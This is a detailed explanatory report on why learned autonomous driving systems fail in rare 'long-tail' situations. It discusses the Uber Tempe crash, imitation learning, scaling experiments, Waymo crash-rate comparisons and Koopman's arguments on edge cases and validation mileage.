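# Why learned driving systems fail in rare situations, and whether sensor fusion can correct a wrong forecast

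## How a driving system combines sensors, maps and forecasts

A driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, accelerate and brake an automated car in place of a human. US safety filings use the term automated driving system, or ADS. The most familiar automated cars are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

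Much of the software in such cars consists of models trained on recorded or simulated driving. A learned planner is a model of this kind that outputs the path the car should take. It tends to do well in situations that are common in its training data. Engineers call the situations that rarely or never appear in the data the long tail. *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) quotes Waymo's description of 4,000 recorded segments of this sort, including construction zones during marathons and pedestrians falling off scooters. Waymo put the frequency of such events at less than 0.003% of daily driving, but a fleet that covers millions of miles a week will still meet some of them.

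Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, and often stored or predicted information, into one estimate of the surroundings. This report covers why learned driving systems fail in rare situations, and whether sensor fusion can correct the error when a map, a weather alert or a predicted movement contradicts the sensor data.

### One decision, step by step

The older, modular way to build a driving system splits the work among separate programs, each passing its result to the next. A fatal crash in 2018 illustrates the whole sequence, because the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the timing of the last seconds before impact. On the night of March 18, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system was heading north through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

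A driving system starts with raw measurements from its sensors, which in the Uber car included lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their reflections, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras add colour and text, such as the state of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

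Next the system works out where the car is by matching its measurements against a stored map, a step called localisation. The Uber system could drive itself only on designated routes that the company had mapped in advance.

Perception comes next. The system detects that something is there, classifies it, and tracks it by linking detections from successive moments into one object with a speed and a direction. In Tempe the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her until the crash.

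The system then predicts where each road user will go. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes how Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does this. The software draws the scene from above as an image with about 60 layers, one of which might mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. A neural network uses this image to predict a set of possible paths for every moving road user up to about eight seconds ahead, and assigns each path a probability.

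The Uber system went wrong at this step. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes investigators as saying that the system could not correctly predict the woman's path because its classification of her kept changing. The system's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Planning uses the predictions to set the car's own path and speed. Keskar and colleagues distinguish the two tasks by noting that a prediction has one correct answer, which is what the other road user really does, while several different plans may be equally good. The Uber system had not predicted a collision, so its planner did not slow the car for the woman. The car was slowing slightly only because its route had a right turn ahead.

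The last step, control, converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands, usually through a feedback loop that keeps measuring and correcting the gap between the planned and actual motion. In Tempe, the system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the crash. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. She had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her.

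That was a test system from 2018, and Uber changed it considerably afterwards, but the case still shows how one error can affect the rest of a system. The sensors detected the woman in good time, and every later step then used a wrong classification of her and a wrong forecast of her path.

### Training the whole chain at once

Modular systems let engineers inspect what passes from one program to the next, find the faulty program and replace it. But in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) argue that it is impossible to write a rule for every odd situation on a city street. Modular systems can also lose information between programs. A perception program may score well on finding objects and still leave out something the planner needs, which the planner cannot recover.

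Engineers have responded with end-to-end driving, in which they train one model, or several connected ones, to turn sensor data into a path or direct control commands, and judge every part by the resulting driving. Keskar and colleagues worked on a small example, in which a model receives images from eight cameras (they used three), the car's recent positions, speeds and accelerations, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The model must output 20 points that mark the car's path over the next five seconds.

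*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes two main ways to train such a model, imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

Imitation learning is copying. The training data consist of recorded moments, and each moment pairs what the sensors registered with what a competent driver did next. The model proposes a path, a program measures how far it lies from the driver's path, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to shrink the gap. With *o* for the sensor data, *c* for the route instruction, *a* for the driver's action and π for the planner with weights θ, training looks for the θ that minimises

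Σ distance( π_θ(*o*, *c*), *a* )

summed over all the recorded moments. The route instruction has to be there because the same view of a junction can call for a left turn on one trip and a right turn on the next.

The formula has no term for safety. It rewards the system for driving like the recorded driver, and it weights each situation by how often it occurs in the recordings, so rare situations have little effect on the total.

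*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a second weakness. Competent drivers seldom drift partway out of a lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. After a small error, the model is in a state it has little training for, where it makes a larger error and can end up off the route or in a collision. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it drives in.

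A model can also copy the right action by relying on the wrong inputs. When Keskar and colleagues replaced the camera views with blank images in one version of their planner, its average distance from the recorded path hardly changed. The planner relied mostly on the car's own recent motion. This works quite well on an ordinary stretch of road, where a car usually keeps doing what it was doing, but it doesn't help with an obstacle that only the cameras can detect.

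Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward instead of recorded driving. The model drives in a simulator, which can stage rare and dangerous events on demand, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well on safety margins, smoothness or progress. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage recipe in which the model first learns general competence by imitation, then learns to handle unusual cases by reinforcement. They also identify the difficulty of designing a good reward and building a realistic simulator as weak points.

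In practice the two designs have become more alike. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network in 2024. Waymo, often seen as still using a modular design, described a mixed one in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) interprets unusual scenes, and a third component turns the output of both into predictions and a path. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not how many parts it has. The newsletter's author suspects that the real differences are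 smaller than either company likes to admit. That seems right, though neither company publishes enough for outsiders to be sure.

### What is in the system before it measures anything

Fusion combines observations, which are what the car's own sensors report now, with prior information, which the system had before the latest measurement. Prior information makes up a good part of what enters the estimate, although fusion is usually described in terms of sensors. It enters at five points.

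| Prior information | Where it enters | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed map (lanes, junctions, signals, speed limits) | Localisation, prediction and planning | When the operator updates the map |
| Route | Planning | With each trip or detour |
| Operating limits, including weather limits | Before a trip, and during it if conditions change | When the operator revises them or an alert arrives |
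| Predicted motions of other road users | Planning | Several times a second |
| Regularities in a model's weights | Every learned step | When engineers retrain the model |

Companies disagree most openly about the map. Waymo treats it as an input alongside the sensors, most helpful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Elon Musk told investors in 2019 that detailed maps were a mistake because a car that needs one will fail when the road changes. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that remark and Musk's wider case against lidar.

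Operating limits, technically called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, times and weather in which a driving system may run. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition, which covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. These limits are a form of information, because a rule that keeps cars off a certain road in heavy rain contains a claim about that road, made before any car arrives. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* adds that when the conditions no longer hold, the car should hand control back to a human or bring itself to a safe state.

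The weights are the hardest of the five to inspect. Uber's engineers could check their design afterward and find that it did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. A planner trained on streets where hardly anyone does this could learn much the same assumption without it appearing in any line of code.

### Weather forecasts and motion forecasts

The word "forecast" has two very different meanings in this field. One is a weather forecast, which usually affects a whole fleet, before or during a trip. On Christmas Day 2025, Waymo suspended its service across the San Francisco Bay Area because of a National Weather Service flash flood warning, without any car having to encounter water first. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reproduces the app notice that gave this reason.

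Such alerts are coarse because weather stations typically stand at airports and weather radar does not directly sense conditions close to the ground. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) points out that conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ a good deal from those in the city's Sunset district. Waymo used its cars as mobile weather stations and combined their readings into a fog map. It reported that the cars could detect drizzle that the local weather radar missed. These observations from the road correct the prior information, but they do so for the fleet as a whole and over minutes or hours.

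A motion forecast predicts where one road user, such as a cyclist or a truck, will go over the next few seconds. Zoox recalculates its forecasts every tenth of a second, in which time a car at 45 mph travels about two metres. The system therefore has many chances to correct a wrong forecast before it matters, but these may not be enough. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system received new measurements for more than five seconds and kept misinterpreting them.

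### Four places where a failure can start

Driving systems fail to detect some hazards. In 2016 and 2019, Tesla cars running the Autopilot driver-assistance feature drove into the sides of white trucks crossing Florida highways. Miller reports that investigators found the vision systems had failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

Other hazards register as the wrong thing, as the woman in Tempe did.

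A system can also recognise a hazard and respond badly. In April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo reported this to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Lastly, the car may be somewhere its operating limits should have excluded. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to guide its operations, but one of its cars in Atlanta reached a flooded road before the agency issued any alert, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

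Real incidents do not always fit one type of failure. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" a misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards. The right repair depends on the cause. Another sensor might have revealed the white truck, but it would do little for a car that had already detected the water and kept going.

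Four views compete over what to fix:

- Rare situations are mostly a shortage of examples, so more driving data and larger models will cover them.
- Pattern recognition is itself the limit, and a car needs a different kind of system that can reason about things it has never met.
- Cars need more kinds of sensor, so that one can catch what another misses.
- No planner will ever be complete, so safety has to come from outside it, through strict operating limits and mechanisms that can overrule its choices.

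## The view that more data and larger models will cover rare situations

If rare failures come from a shortage of examples, a company can fix them by buying more driving data and the computing power to train a larger model on it. It doesn't need a new kind of system.

Waymo (2024) wrote in *AI and ML at Waymo* that its models "can learn and improve" with every mile its cars drive. In the Waymo report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) list larger training sets as the way to improve performance in rare situations. Tesla acted on a similar expectation when it replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network.

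A fleet could drive for decades without meeting every odd event, but proponents reply that it doesn't have to. A simulator can generate events that no car has met, and a model trained on internet images and text already has some information about elephants, floods and burning buildings. Much of the recent work builds on the idea that events that are rare on the road may be common in other data.

### Finding rare moments in recorded driving

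The cheapest source of rare examples is driving that a fleet has already done. Nobody can watch all of it, so engineers write programs that pick out the moments worth keeping. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, describe a small version of such a search:

1. A vision-language model receives the front-camera images, the car's speed and turning, and some map context. It marks the stretches where the driver faced a real decision.
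2. The planner proposes a path for each marked stretch, and a program compares it with the path the human took. A stretch stays in the set only if the planner's error exceeds the average for that route by at least half a metre.
3. The program then keeps only moments that cluster at the same spot on the map, which removes scattered oddities.

The remaining moments look difficult and are also hard for the planner to handle. Waymo uses a component called the Critic for part of this job. Waymo says it evaluates the driving software's performance and identifies where the software needs to improve.

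Imitation learning weights each situation by how often it occurs in the recordings, but engineers can change those weights when they retrain the system. If one kind of event makes up 0.003% of the recordings and is sampled a thousand times as often during training, its share rises to about 3%. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues assembled 4 million driving examples from 23 kinds of scenario in a 2024 study and got significant gains from raising the share of rare scenes.

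Frequent retraining on unusual cases can erase skills the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Repeating the same few recordings, such as those of six flooded streets, doesn't add variety either. Zhu and colleagues argue that layouts, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic combine in too many ways for anyone to cover them all.

### Generating scenes the fleet has never met

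Learned simulators are meant to supply the missing variety. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one that Waymo built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and had already been trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that the driving system receives generated scenes in the same form as data from its own sensors.

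Engineers can control the scene by changing what the Waymo car does in a recorded drive, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or describing what they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Wayve, a British developer, had earlier built a related model, GAIA-1, which generates driving video. Wayve trained it on 4,700 hours of driving, and Baniodeh and colleagues report that its output improved with model size and computing power.

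Reinforcement learning can train a planner in such scenes. After every action, the simulator computes what the sensors would register next, so the planner faces the consequences of its own errors and gets practice in recovering from them. Imitation learning does not provide this practice.

A simulator can generate images and lidar data for a flooded street, but somebody still has to decide how deep the water is and whether the car should stop, so that the program scoring the driving has a correct answer. Waymo published its simulated flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026. Two months later, one of its cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on. Having the simulator therefore doesn't guarantee that a company's cars will handle floodwater correctly, though the incident doesn't prove that this kind of practice fails, because Waymo's announcement includes no results on how the planner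 behaved in simulated water.

### Borrowing general knowledge: HERMES

Vision-language models are another way to deal with unfamiliar scenes. They are trained on huge amounts of text and images from outside driving, and they can describe a scene in words before a planner acts on it.

Tang, You and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, split the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one, much as Waymo does. Their large model runs in a data centre and receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and the intended manoeuvre. It fills in five fields:

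- a description of the scene, including any unusual hazards
- a risk level (low, medium or high)
- a manoeuvre, such as turning left or stopping
- a short instruction, such as to yield or brake
- a reason for that instruction

Another program converts this text into lists of numbers. A small driving network combines these with the camera images and the car's recent motion, and outputs a path for the next five seconds. The planning advice enters the network with a weight of only 0.3, because Tang and colleagues expected a model working live to sometimes give bad advice.

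HERMES was trained and tested on Waymo's collection of about 4,000 rare segments, roughly 12 hours of driving. The main score is an estimate of how highly human raters would rate the planned path. HERMES scored 7.39, and the best of four earlier models scored 7.17. Over five seconds, its planned path was on average 3.31 metres from the reference path, compared with 3.59 for the closest competitor. HERMES led in ten of eleven categories, including construction zones and debris on the road, and came second for cyclists.

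Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the system and scored it on separate validation data. Without the text, the score dropped from 6.81 to 6.21, so the general knowledge helped. Without the car's recent motion, it dropped further, to 5.51. Keskar and colleagues' planner relied on recent motion in a similar way.

HERMES has not yet been tested in a moving car or a simulator. It proposed one path for each recorded scene and never had to respond to the results of following that path. Tang and colleagues also generated the text in advance, whereas a moving car would need to receive it within moments over a data link. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 instead uses a single model trained both to reason about causes and to predict the car's action. Tang and colleagues note that its developers reported better performance in long-tail conditions.

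Waymo is cautious about relying on model size. A Waymo executive says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a car on the road can't just try again.

### Repairing one place at a time: CLAP

Zhu and colleagues observed that many failures recur at particular places, such as a long-running construction zone or an awkward junction. Their method, CLAP, gives the driving model a separate correction for each place without changing the model's weights. Each correction is a soft prompt, a set of numbers in the form the model uses internally for words, but not matching any real word.

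In the deployment they propose, cars upload their difficult moments at a location to a central server. The server first trains one prompt to push the model's internal representations of difficult and ordinary moments apart. This yields a direction in the model's internal space that separates the two at that location. The server then trains a second prompt to minimise

*L* = *L*_plan + 0.1 *L*_dir + 0.1 *L*_reg

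The first term measures the distance between the planned path and the human's path in difficult moments. The second rewards changes along the direction just found, and the third penalises any change to ordinary moments. Cars that later approach the location download the finished prompts.

Zhu and colleagues tested CLAP on 42 locations with three driving models. They also tried a more obvious remedy, a written warning, for example about construction ahead. The table shows the average distance from the human's path over four seconds, only for difficult moments.

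| Driving model | Unmodified | With a written warning | With CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 2.13 m | 2.14 m | 1.43 m |
| Alpamayo-R1.5 (Nvidia) | 3.00 m | 3.13 m | 2.28 m |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 2.12 m | 2.58 m | 1.80 m |

CLAP cut the error by 24% on average and did not make ordinary driving worse. This result calls for some caution because Zhu and colleagues chose the difficult moments partly for the unmodified model's large errors, and almost any change to a model tends to look good on the cases where the original did worst. However, the written warnings had the same advantage but did not help, so a car can evidently receive a correct warning in plain language without planning any better.

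In an earlier experiment in the same work, Zhu and colleagues trained one shared prompt on difficult moments from four locations and compared it with four separate prompts. The shared prompt had four times as many examples but reduced the error by only 9.8%, compared with 16.9% for the separate ones, and it made ordinary driving 5% worse. They concluded that data was not the bottleneck. That holds for a short prompt, which can store very little, but retraining the whole model might not have the same limit.

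Synthetic training data reduced error in their tests. When they used an image-editing model to add rain and dusk to the test scenes, ReCogDrive's error with CLAP rose from 1.43 to 1.88 metres. After they added generated weather to the training images, it fell to 1.29 metres. The rain in the test was also artificial, so the result may not carry over to real rain.

CLAP also can help a car at a given place only after an earlier car has had trouble there. This makes it useful for a construction zone that lasts for months, but it would do little for a street that floods once, for an hour.

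### What scaling experiments have measured

The claim that larger models and more data improve driving has good experimental support. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 0.9 and 118 million weights, on recordings of Waymo's human safety drivers. The full set covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers modelled the prediction error as

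*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training examples. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that come from fitting the formula to results. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model.

The error fell steadily as computing power increased. The estimated best use of ten times the computing power is a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Returns diminish, because if ten times the computing power halves the removable part of the error, halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

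A better forecast doesn't guarantee better driving, and earlier studies often found a poor match between the two. So Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their models to drive a simulated car along a route in 30-second scenarios, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. They counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or made far more or far less progress than the human driver had. Failures also declined as computing power rose. The researchers suggest that earlier work found a poor match because those studies compared models of different designs, while their own models differed only in scale.

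Driving models also needed far more data for their size than language models. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that less common driving behaviour takes many examples to learn. A fleet can gather some of these examples by observing other road users, since ten miles of their driving were as useful for training as two or three miles of the safety drivers' own.

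Other groups report similar trends. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found significant gains from larger models on Waymo's public motion dataset, provided there was enough training data. Yao and colleagues (2025) warn, however, that their largest models began to overfit, fitting the training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

There are two reasons not to extrapolate these curves to rare situations. First, Waymo's curve was already flattening. A formula with a fixed floor fitted the results clearly better than one without, although the floor may come from the limited dataset or the simplified input rather than from driving itself. Second, and more important here, the curves show average error over data that, as Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge, is mostly uneventful driving such as going straight. The average can keep falling while the error on one rare kind of scene stays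 the same.

### Crash rates against human drivers

The strongest evidence for this view comes from crash rates on real roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study that Waymo counts among its own research, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It sorts crashes into 11 types and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo summarises the results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

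Waymo's safety data now extend to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than the human average. In absolute terms, that is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The figure was 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles and 94% in its June 2026 update, at 220 million. For crashes with any reported injury the reduction was 82%, and it varied a good deal by type:

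| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear between vehicles | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

All counts include crashes that were the other party's fault. Waymo produced these figures, but it used crash reports required by NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The human injury rate includes an upward correction because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways, does not adjust for time of day, and includes all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. None of this seems likely to explain a gap this large.

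Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be this low if its cars could not handle unusual events. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly encounters hard situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. The argument is fair for hazards that cause many human crashes, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to training data and large models, because the same cars also rely on lidar, detailed maps, weather limits and remote staff.

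### Why a low average can hide a repeated failure

A crash rate is a weighted average. If *p*_k is the share of miles a fleet drives in situation *k*, and *r*_k is its crash rate there, the overall rate is

*R* = Σ *p*_k *r*_k

When *p*_k is very small, even a very large *r*_k barely changes the overall rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in a million is on a flooded road, that the car wrongly drives into the water on half of those miles, and that one such error in ten injures someone. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would make about 135 of these errors. They would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's present rate of 0.67, which would then be 81% below the human benchmark of 3.77 instead of 82%.

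These comparisons would leave out most such errors because they count only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. A car that stalls in floodwater without hurting anyone, or illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, does not add to the injury rate. Waymo recalled its software because of the school bus fault.

Errors are also more likely to repeat across a fleet than among human drivers. When one person misjudges a closed lane, the next driver may well judge it correctly. Waymo's cars share their software, and in May 2026 seven of them drove between cones into freeway construction. Retraining can correct a shared fault across the fleet at once, but until then every car that meets the same conditions is liable to make the same mistake.

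## The view that pattern recognition is itself the limit

Critics of relying on more data make two claims that are often confused. The weaker claim is that rare events come in too many kinds for any fleet or simulator to cover. The stronger claim is that a model trained to reproduce patterns doesn't learn causes or physics, so extra examples won't prepare it for a really new situation. Someone can accept the weaker claim and still expect learned planners to drive safely, as long as they respond sensibly to most events missing from their training data.

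### Too many kinds of surprise

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he uses the term edge case for anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, whether or not a person would find it strange. A construction vest is an edge case for a car whose developers avoided construction zones while collecting data.

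Some edge cases are gaps in the training data. A model trained only on dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as either one, and it has no examples of flooded or frozen roads. Developers can fill such gaps by collecting data in the missing conditions.

Koopman considers new combinations of ordinary things a harder problem. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action in these cases depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

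Twenty yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether it is raining or whether a worker is present, allow 2^20 combinations, or just over a million. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on rare problems in general, concludes that fixing one such problem won't fix the others, so a company can keep making repairs without getting the failure rate close to zero.

Waymo accepted part of this view early on, when it was still Google's self-driving car project. Its *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) concedes that even a million miles or more of testing would not show everything that could happen, so the company had set up a team to think up odd situations and stage them on a test track.

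Koopman objects that test tracks and simulators only cover situations that somebody thought of. He expects generated training data to help with some combinations but not enough. The objection is weaker against a simulator that automatically recombines weather, road layouts and traffic, though somebody still has to choose what it varies.

He goes too far when he writes that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has by definition met an edge case, because it was under-trained for that event. No incident could then count against his view. In the April 2026 flood incident, Waymo's car had detected the water but kept going. Calling this a gap in the training data does not help decide whether the fix is more data or a firm rule to stop.

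### The arithmetic of unseen events

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a small calculation to show that the number of kinds of surprise matters a great deal. He assumed that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and that its developers test it for a billion miles, which he equated to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

- If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times during testing, and with luck the developers fix them all.
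- If there are 100,000 kinds, testing reveals only 1% of them. After the developers fix every one of those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is practically no improvement.

A more general formula covers kinds that are not equally common. Let *p*_i be the probability that a rare event is of kind *i*, and suppose a company has recorded *n* rare events. The chance that none of them was of kind *i* is (1 − *p*_i)^n. Multiplying this by the chance that the next event is of kind *i*, and adding up over all kinds, gives the chance that the next event is of a kind the company has never recorded:

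*P*(new) = Σ *p*_i (1 − *p*_i)^n

The table shows the result for two imaginary worlds. In the heavy-tailed one, the second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third most common occurs one-third as often, and so on down to the millionth.

| Kinds of rare event | Events recorded | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, equally common | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000, equally common | 10,000 | under 0.005% |
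| 1 million, heavy-tailed | 5,000 | 51% |
| 1 million, heavy-tailed | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 million, heavy-tailed | 2.2 million | 10% |

Collecting data solves the problem in the first scenario, but doubling the data barely helps in the second. There, the company would need about 440 times as many events as it started with to reach 10%.

Both worlds are illustrations, and it is not clear which one real roads resemble more. Koopman's own slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A company could use the Good–Turing estimate to find the chance that its next rare event will be of a new kind, dividing the number of events that are the only one of their kind in its records by the total number of events. If half of a company's 5,000 rare events were one of a kind, the next one would have roughly an even chance of being new. The result would still depend on how finely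 the company divided events into kinds.

The formula also treats the kinds as unrelated, an assumption rejected by people who expect models to generalise. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) takes rare cases seriously but points out that a case can be absent from development without being difficult. A car does not need training data on elephants to stop for a large object in its lane. If a planner handled 99 of every 100 new kinds correctly, the 51% in the table would lead to errors in only about 0.5% of rare events. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well a model handles a kind of event it has no examples of, and counting kinds can't settle that.

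The same paper notes that developers must still determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk, because ISO 21448, an international safety standard, requires it. The data they would use may contain few such cases or none.

Koopman thinks a company needs to catch only enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and that this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Waymo's injury crash rates are already well below the human average, so his estimate only makes sense if the standard is stricter than that average.

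### Why one known rare event is still hard to learn

*Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a problem that would remain even if there were only one kind of dangerous event. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each based on a batch of recorded moments. If an event occurs in one moment in a million and each batch contains 1,000 moments, only about one batch in a thousand will include the event. The rest adjust the weights without any information about it.

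The rarity of failures also makes testing difficult. Engineers need about 100 failures to estimate a failure rate to within roughly 10%. If one moment in a million contains a failure, they have to examine about 100 million moments. They can't easily pick out the dangerous moments in advance, because a traffic scene has so many variables.

One reply is to stop sampling training data at random. Engineers already raise the share of rare scenes in training, and they can stage such scenes at will in a simulator. Liu and Feng also suggest training on data with a higher proportion of rare events and developing models that generalise better. Adding rare scenes works well for events that engineers can recognise and describe, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but it doesn't help with kinds of events that nobody has thought of.

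### How many miles would prove a car safe

Rarity also limits what a company can prove by driving. In 2016, researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, calculated that automated cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, before their crash record alone showed that they were safe, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025). The fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

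The simplest version of the calculation assumes crashes happen independently, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without a crash is then e^(−λ*m*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a company has to drive without a crash until this chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/λ miles, or three times the average distance between crashes at that rate.

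Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied this to New York's taxis, which had one crash with a death or serious injury about every 134 million miles. An automated fleet would need to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it matched them. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the 2024 US rate as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to match with the same confidence.

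Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. RAND estimated that this would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. At the 2024 death rate, it would take about 8.1 billion.

RAND's thought experiment assumed 100 test cars driving around the clock, whereas Waymo's fleet had covered 271 million miles by June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so few that Waymo still doesn't judge fatal crashes separately. Crashes with serious injuries are more common, so the same mileage is already enough to draw a conclusion about them.

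Safety engineers discussed the RAND paper on a mailing list in December 2025. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that RAND asked whether a car is safe enough to release, not whether a fleet already on the road has proved safe. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. They can see that most airliners have had few accidents, but they must certify a new type before it has a safety record.

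In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini explained that the calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Koopman (2025), replying to the same discussion, said that every software update potentially invalidates the miles driven before it, and that companies have an incentive to choose a human benchmark that makes them look good.

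*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) questions the assumption of independence, because a flood or a Halloween crowd can affect many cars at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman imagines a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in a power cut. If 98% respond correctly, the other 20 are in trouble at the same moment.

The calculation's assumption of independence is a real weakness, but resetting the count after every update seems too strict, because it would make almost all road evidence worthless. Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 95% as it drove more miles and kept changing its software. The number of crashes is small, but an update that undid most of the earlier reduction would probably have shown up in these figures.

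### Small errors that build up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly errors can grow when a planner trained by imitation drifts outside its training data.

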